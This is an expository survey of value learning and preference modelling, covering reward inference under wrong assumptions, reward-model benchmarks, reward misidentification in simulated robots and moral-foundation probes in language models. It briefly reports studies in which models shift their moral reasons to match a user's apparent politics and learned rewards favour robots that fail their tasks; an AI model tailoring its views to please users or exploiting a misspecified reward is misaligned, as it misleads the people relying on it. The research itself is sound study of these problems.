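The second result concerns patience. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The two rooms from the previous section show how this can happen. The agent has a real discount factor of 0.9, and it goes to room B and stays there. An observer who believes the factor is 0.89 could explain this with rewards of 110 for staying in A, 1,000 for leaving A, 1 for staying in B and −889 for leaving B. The large numbers come from potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor the observer assumed.

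| Plan, starting in room A | Value with a discount factor of 0.89 | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | 1,008 | 1,009 |
| Stay in A for ever | 1,000 | 1,100 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, the inferred rewards explain the agent's behaviour. But a machine that used them to plan at the agent's real discount factor would keep the agent in A forever, where it gets nothing it wants. Skalse and Abate prove that errors in the transition probabilities, such as the odds that a lottery ticket wins, can cause the same problem. A wrong value of β, by contrast, only rescales the inferred rewards, without changing the ranking of policies.

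An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a guest takes salad after the cake has run out, an observer who thinks there was cake left will infer that the guest prefers salad. Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in work that Skalse and Abate cite, found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic for reward inference.

These results concern the worst case, as did the earlier theorem about new environments, and a prior in favour of moderate rewards would rule out numbers like 1,000 and −889. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Observers can also reduce the errors themselves. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have proved that choices can reveal the discount factor if people's beliefs are accurate and their rewards meet certain conditions. Still, the theorems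 show that predicting behaviour almost perfectly is not enough to make a model of human error trustworthy.

### Whether the gap is permanent

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of a much older problem, which David Hume described in the eighteenth century: facts about what *is* the case do not imply a conclusion about what *ought* to be without a premise about what ought to be. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that data about behaviour will never settle what a machine should value. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and "no amount of additional behavioral data resolves this ambiguity".

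His example does not quite support the conclusion. Whether somebody misunderstood a question or was trying to fit in is a fact about them. An observer could find evidence of misunderstanding by explaining the question again, and of conformity by asking in private. These inferences from some facts to others require assumptions about how minds work, as the theorem shows, but so do inferences about memory or pain, and nobody thinks Hume's is-ought gap rules those out. If values are psychological facts, as de Font-Reaulx takes them to be, a machine could in principle be right about them without deriving an "ought" from an "is".

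Hume's gap does apply to what a machine should do with those facts. Even if it knew everything about the man and the cake, including how much he enjoys it, what he tells his doctor and how he feels the next morning, those facts would not determine whether it should act on what he wants at dinner or on what he wishes he wanted. The gap also affects the idea of what people would endorse on reflection. A week of quiet thought and a week with a persuasive cult might both change the man's mind, so someone has to decide which kinds of reflection count.

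Value learning will therefore always need a normative premise, but people can state such premises, argue about them and agree on some. Most would accept, for example, that a man's cravings shouldn't always overrule his plans. Spizzirri replies that such an assumption only moves the gap without closing it. His example is the assumption that a person's values form a utility function, which he rejects because he thinks values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. That is an objection to one premise, and a machine could use another that allows some options to be incomparable, though it would still sometimes have to choose between them.

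He proposes keeping a machine's values open to revision instead of fixing them in advance. This would help when circumstances change or the first premise was bad. But a machine that revises its values based on how people respond has to interpret their responses. If the man complains when it takes the cake away, it must decide whether to treat his complaint as a correction or as a mistake.

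## Experiments on what preference models generalise

Chatbot developers have to train preference models without a full account of human error, so they use people's comparisons and assume that people judge correctly more often than not. What a model learns also depends on its prior. Researchers have studied this prior by giving models choices with two possible reasons that always occur together, then testing the models on choices where the reasons are separated.

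### From comparisons to scores

Most preference models, or reward models, use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y* to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

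Developers usually start with a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the response's score. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability it gives to the choices people made, by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.5 and the other scores 1. The model gives the person's choice a probability of 38%, so the penalty is 0.97. If an adjustment changes the scores to 1.5 and 0, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20.

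The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves every prediction unchanged. A model could add 50 points to every answer about tax and fit the data equally well. This does no harm when a chatbot chooses between two answers to the same question, but it means that developers can't use the scores to find out whether the chatbot answers questions about tax better than questions about grief.

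Comparisons also don't show why someone preferred a response. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model represents the differences between two options as numbers in a common format, then treats them all as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

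Those numbers can greatly affect what the model predicts. Suppose a model scores Anna's options by adding up kindness and politeness, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Every training example compares an option that is both kind and polite with one that is neither. Standard training raises each weight in proportion to the number that represents the quality. If the model represents kindness as 1 and politeness as 2, the weights might reach 0.6 and 1.2. The kind and polite option then scores 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3, which fits Anna's choices well. But a kind, rude option scores only 0.6 and a polite, unkind one scores 2.4, so the model predicts with 86% probability that she will choose politeness over kindness, even though her choices gave no evidence for this. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the prediction.

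### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models interpret confounded choices of this kind. In each trial, a model sees a user repeatedly choose between two AI agents, and one value always comes with one surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an agent that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behaviour. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but never adapts, or one that corrects past errors and adapts. If it picks the agent that avoids harm, its prediction follows the value rather than the surface feature.

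The benchmark covers eleven values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, such as honesty and justice, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and concern for everyone's welfare. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined values and features into 400 sets across eight settings, including healthcare and law. Models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples from a set before each of ten test questions, for a total of 12,000 questions.

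Only 30% of the 104,725 usable answers from nine models followed the value. The table gives the result for each model and for two follow-up experiments.

| Predictions that followed the value (%) | Ordinary prompt | Told to reason step by step | Told to follow the underlying value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
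| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| All models | 30 | 25 | 33 |

The examples in an ordinary prompt cannot show which prediction is right, as in the case where Anna's kind option was always the polite one. Adding examples should therefore make no difference, and it made almost none. The models followed the value in 31% of cases after 5 examples and in 30% after 20 or 40.

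The 30% score therefore measures the models' prior, not their accuracy. A model that always followed the value would be wrong about every user who simply liked adaptive agents. To judge whether the models' prior is bad, we would need to know how often real users choose for each kind of reason. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, but they give an example in which following the surface feature would serve the user badly. A patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that recommended only family doctors might keep the patient from a specialist who would explain things just as well.

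The prior can't fully explain the last experiment in the table, where the instructions told the models to follow the value but the share of predictions that did so rose only to 33%. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options represented, the models answered accurately, so their main difficulty may have been working out the value from the examples. Reasoning step by step made them follow the value less often, and their explanations frequently mentioned surface features.

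Larger models did no better overall. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared five pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family, and the smaller one followed the value more often in three of them. The average difference was 7 percentage points. The choice of value mattered more. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and concern for everyone's welfare in 42%, and did worst on honesty and self-improvement. They were more likely to follow values they had rated as unpopular or distinctive, perhaps because an unusual value is easier to notice in a set of examples.

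Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested their materials on people. When told which of two values a user preferred, people correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another check, people matched options to the intended values and features in 98% of 210 trials. But neither check asked people to make predictions from the confounded examples, as the models did, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%, and people might also follow surface features quite often.

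All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The benchmark also tests only what an already trained language model infers from examples in its prompt. Training a reward model on comparisons changes the network's weights, so it could give different results.

### Accurate models that teach the wrong thing

Robotics researchers had already found the same problem in trained reward models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true reward, so they could check what each reward model had learned. They then trained one set of robots on the learned rewards and another on the true rewards.

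| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores as the spoon's position relative to the mouth fell from, say, 10 centimetres in front to 0. But it had learned to reward a lower position value rather than a shorter distance, so it gave a still higher score at −10 centimetres, behind the patient's head.

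The accuracy figures did not reveal the error because the new comparisons involved the same kinds of movement as the training data. Training a robot on the learned reward favours whatever movements score highest, and this led the robot to movements that were absent from the reward model's training data. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the badly trained robot higher than the one that did the task properly.

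Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, which means relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning. More data and larger networks did not reliably prevent it. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles helped with reaching but not with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. Adding random mistakes to the comparisons made the robots perform much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high.

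Some failures came from missing information. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth after spilling the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested reward models for chatbots on a much less ambiguous problem. People want different answers to the same question, and they often say what they want. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then rewrote the request four times, once to suit each response. In a set about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model passes if it gives the highest score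 to the matching response.

The best of 24 model configurations was right 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models compared only two responses, the best result was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. Confounding in the test cannot explain these scores, because the prompt contains the information needed to choose. The reward models may have learned a general idea of a good response and given too little weight to what the user asked for.

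They were also sensitive to wording. The 49.27% score came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which Zhou and Li asked to rank the four responses. When they reworded a request in two ways, the model gave the same ranking for all three versions in only 16% of cases. A purpose-built reward model about a thirtieth of its size scored 49.16% and was consistent in 58% of cases.

RMGAP shows more about taste than about morality, because its responses differ only in style, such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models wrote all the responses and the new requests, and Zhou and Li checked a random 20% of the sets by hand. They did not test whether a chatbot trained with a higher-scoring reward model would serve people better.

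### Two reward models from the same data

Some developers train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The chatbot can then serve as an *implicit* reward model. Its score for a response is β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained chatbot would write response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability before training, and β sets the scale. If training raises a response's probability from 1% to 4%, its score is 1.39 with β at 1. An *explicit* reward model instead calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

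In Zhou and Li's test, an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the better of two responses 63% of the time, and a DPO model of the same size and family did so 55% of the time. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause of such gaps by training both kinds of model from the same starting network, on the same comparisons and with the same objective.

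In one study's simplest experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed with it. They wrote four responses of each type, and both kinds of model learned to rank them perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, almost always scoring disagreement above agreement.

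One-word responses show part of the reason. Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", and the comparisons don't include "Sure" or "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that, if training changes only the network's last layer, the implicit scores of the two unseen words stay equal, so the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can do better because the network may already represent "Yes" and "Sure" as similar. With longer responses, training can even lower an implicit model's score for a paraphrase of a preferred response.

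Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, although they couldn't produce a single correct route.

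After training on general chat, implicit models did worse than explicit models on responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. A small design choice thus gave the two kinds of model different priors, which nobody had chosen for their effect on values.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, called its base model, and also has a prior from the text that the base model learned from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to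 words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists call agency, while those built on Gemma did so for words about love and relationships, which psychologists call communion. On average, the top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group.

The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before they were trained to follow instructions. To check whether preference training removed it, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma, using identical settings and the same roughly 77,000 comparisons. The difference narrowed over about the first third of training and then stayed roughly the same.

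In a separate series of runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as comparisons increased and was small at around 100,000. But reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team had used a method designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

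One-word answers to a broad question are a narrow measure of values, and a different ranking of "freedom" and "love" may have little effect on most conversations. Still, the training runs with identical data isolate the effect of the base model. People who compare chatbot answers rarely choose between freedom and love, so their comparisons probably provide little evidence about how to rank the two, and the base model's leaning remains. This leaning is a prior specific to values, but it isn't innate in any interesting sense, because the base model learned it from text.

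In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that developers can set such a prior deliberately. They trained two copies of a chatbot on documents that explained its tastes in cheese, one copy's by affordability and the other's by pro-American values. They then trained both on the same conversations, in which the chatbot expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the copy trained on the affordability explanation went on to favour accessible products in art and fashion, while the other favoured pro-American positions on policy.

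Such priors may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the knowledge in language models to improve the prior. They ask a language model why someone might choose each of two options, and group the answers into about ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas. The preference model can use only those dimensions to explain a person's choices. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this predicted people's further choices better than dimensions picked at random. Letting people correct the model's statements about their preferences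 could improve the predictions further. The prior rules out reasons such as alphabetical order, but also any reason the language model failed to suggest.

### Comparisons that separate causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison as a small experiment, in which the responses are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. They list assumptions that together would let a model learn how people would judge responses that nobody has rated:

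- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those responses.
- **No confounding.** People who judge one kind of text do not differ systematically from people who judge another.
- **Sufficiency.** Some set of underlying qualities, such as truthfulness and length, accounts for how people judge a response.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of those qualities has some chance of appearing in the data.

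Sufficiency allows a model to judge a new text from ratings of other texts with the same qualities. The Deep Value Benchmark violates positivity by design, because some combinations of values and features never appear in its examples. The assumptions are enough for learning, but not all of them are strictly necessary, and data from several different environments may make up for a violation.

Ordinary data often come close to violating positivity. In UltraFeedback, a popular collection of rated chatbot responses, truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar selected training sets with different correlations between the two qualities, and simulated judges who gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. They tested the resulting reward models on new responses with the same correlation as the training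 set, and on responses where the two qualities tended to conflict.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy when the qualities tended to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would hardly notice a problem. Even the model trained without any correlation judged the conflicting responses less accurately, so the fairest measure of the damage is the drop from 64.5% to 57.8% in the last column.

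Enough data of the same kind can still separate the two qualities unless they are perfectly correlated. In a simple linear model, a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − ρ²). Compared with no correlation, a correlation of 0.6 needs about 1.6 times as many examples, 0.9 about 5.3 times as many, and 0.99 about 50 times as many. The number keeps growing as the correlation approaches 1, where the qualities are completely confounded and no amount of such data can separate them.

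Confounding can also come from who writes the prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer answers with more jargon. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged how helpful the responses to ordinary requests were, while others tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmless they were. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with simulated judgments for the missing combinations of prompt type and criterion, such as the harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests. Models trained only on the original combinations were right less than 55% of the time on the missing ones. Accuracy improved when some of the missing combinations were added to the training data, and also when the network was changed to rely less on the type of prompt.

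Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the same Anthropic dataset. None reached 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Oprea and Bâra argue that a single choice conceals many criteria, such as accuracy, safety and politeness. When they gave the models four extra measurements, including a response's length and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84. The higher score does not necessarily mean that the models found the reasons for raters' choices, because length can predict a choice without causing it.

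Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend controlled changes to the responses. A developer could pad a good answer without adding information and ask people to compare the two versions. If people prefer the original, they probably chose longer answers before for some other reason. Twenty qualities that are each either present or absent make more than a million combinations, but 20 kinds of comparison are enough if the qualities have independent effects. In practice they interact, since a summary should be more concise than a story, and it is hard to make an answer more complete without also making it longer. The developer also has to think of a quality before varying it, so the list of qualities to test is itself a prior.

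A few well-chosen comparisons would fix several of the failures above. In the Deep Value Benchmark, a single choice with the value and the surface feature swapped would be strong evidence of which one the user cared about. Training data for the feeding robot could include movements behind the patient's head. Developers need not think of these movements in advance. They can train the robot, watch what it does and ask people to compare the results, which is one of the methods Tien and colleagues suggest. Reward models that neglect the user's request could be trained on pairs of responses where the better one depends on the request. Comparisons about freedom and love could counteract a base model's leaning, at least on that question.

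Other failures need different remedies. The reward model that had no information about the food needs an additional input. Developers would have to compare conversations about different topics to find out whether a chatbot serves taxpayers better than mourners. If raters consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, more varied comparisons would only teach the model that mistake more precisely, because it would learn that raters prefer the more confident answer even when everything else is equal.

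## Studies of what language models learn about values from text

Raters who mistake confidence for accuracy will keep making that mistake no matter how many chatbot answers they compare. But people have written a great deal about being misled by confident speakers, so a language model trained on human writing has evidence of the mistake that the comparisons don't contain. Researchers have studied what such models learn about values by examining both their answers and their internal representations.

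### What writing adds to choices

A single sentence can separate motives that always occur together in someone's behaviour. If Anna's choices have all been both kind and polite, they don't show which she values more, but she shows it when she writes to her sister that she would rather be rude than let a friend make a serious mistake. Text also covers situations that most people never face, such as deciding whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator, which doctors, judges and relatives have described at length.

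People also write about their own mistakes. Christiano raised the difficulty that a full table of someone's behaviour includes their mistakes without labelling them. But the man who always takes the cake may label some of his mistakes by writing in his diary that he wishes he had resisted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too. A planner that makes the man write the opposite of what he wants fits his diary perfectly. To use the diary, an observer has to assume that people usually mean what they write about themselves and are usually right. This is still a normative assumption, but a single general one that can replace many separate assumptions about which kinds of choice are mistakes.

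How much a remark reveals depends on how often people make it insincerely. Suppose people who regret eating cake write "I shouldn't have had that" after 60% of slices, and people who are happy with their choice write it after 20%, because it seems the proper thing to say. One such remark multiplies the odds of regret by 3. If good manners required everyone to make the remark, both figures might be 60%, and it would give no evidence of regret.

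Writing is also selective. Newspapers report murders but not the far more numerous days without one, obituaries praise almost everybody, and most people publish nothing. Writers also contradict one another. A model trained to predict blogs by both vegans and butchers does best by learning both moralities, and training it to predict text doesn't favour either one. Someone who wants to extract human values from such a model must still decide whose writing to use.

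### Reading a network with linear probes

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents the words as long lists of numbers. A linear probe tests what information those numbers contain. Researchers collect sentences that have some property and similar sentences that lack it, and condense the numbers for each sentence into one list. They then train the probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe predicts that the sentence has the property. Training the probe does not change the language model. A probe that works on new sentences shows that the information is present in a simple form, but it does not show that the language model uses it.

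A probe's weights define a direction, so researchers can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles and share no component.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a single moral direction in BERT, a Google model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. Without using labels, they gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" about good, neutral and bad actions, and found the direction along which its representations of them varied most. This direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation, but an action's position along it correlated well with people's opinions. They also asked 29 students 117 yes/no questions and confirmed that context changes moral judgments, as with "kill" and "kill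 time". BERT's scores for having a gun were negative in every context they tried. That matched the students' answers, but many people elsewhere would disagree, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT may reflect mainly the norms of English-speaking cultures.

### Six moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, holds that moral judgment draws on several innate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, as a later addition, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns on three models from the research institute Ai2. One model has about 1.5 billion parameters and another has about 7 billion. The third also has about 7 billion but uses only 1.3 billion at a time.

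The data were 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation. In each pair, one sentence involved the foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Anthropic's Claude generated all the pairs from a set of handwritten examples. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight.

All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of the smallest model, though with only 16 test sentences each, true accuracy could be as low as 79%. The cosines between the probes' directions would be close to 1 if the model represented only a general notion that a sentence was about morality, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated. In a middle layer of the smallest model they averaged 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. For six probes of other properties, such as tense and grammaticality, the average was 0.013. The moral directions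 are therefore distinct but share a component that the others lack.

That component might not be moral, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are also emotionally charged. The other six probes did not include a matched set of emotional sentences with no moral content. Reblitz-Richardson names a test with such a set as the main one still to run.

The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together, should form another. The directions did not form these groups in any layer. Care and sanctity clustered together most consistently, in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. But six items divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random division would match the theory perfectly one time in ten.

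Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the training text, perhaps because writers discuss both care and sanctity as protecting something vulnerable. This is plausible, but the study did not measure those statistics, and the three models learned from similar text. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training models on texts that differ in how often they discuss the foundations together.

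The study also covered 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probe direction for a type of dilemma overlapped more with the directions for its own two foundations than with those for other foundations, but its own two explained only about 12% of it. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, but some of it probably represents style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements.

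### Testing the directions on people's own posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared models with human judgments of text that they had not used to build the models' directions. They used 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were the same models further trained to follow instructions.

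For each of five foundations (they left out liberty), they took about 200 short scenarios and calculated the average difference between a model's representations of those scenarios and of the rest. They used this difference as the foundation's direction, so they didn't need to train a probe. They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction, and checked whether the posts that human readers had labelled with that foundation scored higher than a baseline.

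Labelled posts scored higher on average than baseline posts in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The largest gap was for sanctity in a Qwen model, though across the base models the gap was typically largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. These gaps are modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral concepts as matching the structure of human judgment. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a labelled post outscores a baseline post about 69% of the time with a gap of 0.71 and about 55% of the time with a gap of 0.16, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also kept only posts on which the human labels were confident and named a single foundation, so harder posts would probably give smaller gaps.

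The base models already had the directions, and further training changed them. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 in one Llama model and narrowed all five gaps in one Qwen model. Most of what these models represent about the moral foundations must therefore come from ordinary text.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says, which a probe cannot show. They added a multiple of each direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, increasing the multiple steadily shifted the answers as expected. Adding the directions also shifted answers about politics, in line with the known association between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

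They take the separate directions as support for theories that morality consists of several concerns, not just an aversion to harm. But they had already sorted the scenarios into five categories before they found five directions. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group moral sentences by a model's representations alone, the groups scored at most 0.03 for agreement with the foundations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models contain enough information to draw the psychologists' distinctions, but researchers had to supply the categories.

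Yu and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. Other studies found that models' answers endorse a principle in general but violate it in particular cases, and that the moral reasons they give change to match the apparent politics of the person asking. Training mostly on English text also biases models towards Western values, and 2025 work suggests that this bias may remain even in models trained on many languages.

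### Moral meaning and similar wording

A model could also match human judgments by relying on similar wording between a new case and its training examples. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that models trained on collections of moral examples mostly do this. Each example in their datasets describes a situation and labels the moral foundation behind it. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labeled authority, although they have almost nothing else in common.

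They first trained BERT to predict a foundation from a situation, and compared this with judging whether a film review is positive. As they increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000, accuracy on new reviews kept rising, but accuracy on new moral situations did not improve in one dataset and barely improved in the other.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a gap between which words tend to occur together and what a situation implies. Inconsistent labels would have a similar effect. Many readers would say that throwing a child out of his own party is about care. If the people who labelled the data disagreed, no amount of data could teach a model to predict which label a new situation would get.

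They then trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to write a moral rule or a verdict for each situation. For each new situation, they split a sample of training examples into those the model represented as more similar to it and those it represented as less similar. In 91% to nearly 100% of cases, the model gave a higher average probability to the answers from the more similar examples.

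This shows that the models treat similar cases alike, as any learner that generalises must. The similarity could be in the wording or in the morality, because the researchers measured it with the models' own representations, which might contain both. To find out which, they checked how often the ten most influential training examples shared the new situation's moral foundation. Giving the models extra moral information during training seldom changed that rate. But for film reviews, which the method handles well, only about half of the influential examples had the right label, no better than chance if the two labels are equally common. The check may therefore be a poor test of whether a model has understood.

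Training models to give reasons seems to help. When the larger models learned to name the foundation before writing a rule, the overlap in wording between their rules and human-written ones rose from 0.23 to 0.42 on one of the two datasets. Some of the same researchers extended this work in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They describe a model that refuses a request to shoot immigrants but accepts a cheerful proposal to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. Both express the same hostility, but only the first contains an obviously harmful word.

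Chen and colleagues trained small models to work through what a reply implies, what would follow from it and which moral foundations it violates before correcting it. They report that the training generalized to kinds of problem absent from the training data, including questions that invite stereotypes. A DeepSeek chatbot wrote the explanations the small models learned from, so a model trained on more text already had at least part of what they lacked.

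### Whether pretraining supplies the prior

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, might provide the assumptions needed to learn values. A model trained on text about human concerns could favour the hypothesis that someone dislikes being deceived over the hypothesis that they dislike messages sent on a Tuesday, even before it has any data on that person's choices.

The best evidence for this is a result that Reblitz-Richardson presents for another purpose. He trained the six probes from scratch on successive pretraining checkpoints of the smallest model, using the same sentences each time.

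| Pretraining step | Average accuracy of the probes | Average cosine between their directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 96% to 98% | 0.29 |

At step 0, the network's weights were random, and a probe trained on 32 pairs of sentences learned almost nothing. After 5,000 steps of pretraining, a probe trained on the same 32 pairs recognised a moral foundation in new sentences nearly every time. The labels were the same, so the improvement came from pretraining. On the dilemmas, the probe's direction still ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner more than 95% of the time, but its threshold transferred less well. For authority and loyalty, the original threshold was little better than chance at separating moral from neutral sentences.

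A prior that makes the right hypothesis easy to learn may also make competing hypotheses easy to learn. One participant in the dispute described below made this point in terms of description length. The better a model understands the world, the fewer bits it takes to specify any goal in the model's own terms, and what matters is which goal is simplest. Suppose that without pretraining it would take 1,000 bits to specify what people value and 990 to specify what people praise, and that pretraining reduces these to 30 and 20. Both are then far easier to learn, but praise still takes 10 fewer bits, so a simplicity prior still favours it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

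A model can also have a concept without favouring it. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models could name the values but mostly followed surface features. Reward models also keep some of their base model's leanings, which differ between Llama and Gemma, so pretraining does not supply a single prior. Pretraining reliably gives a model the distinctions that writers make, but developers have to test which of them the model will rely on when the evidence is confounded.

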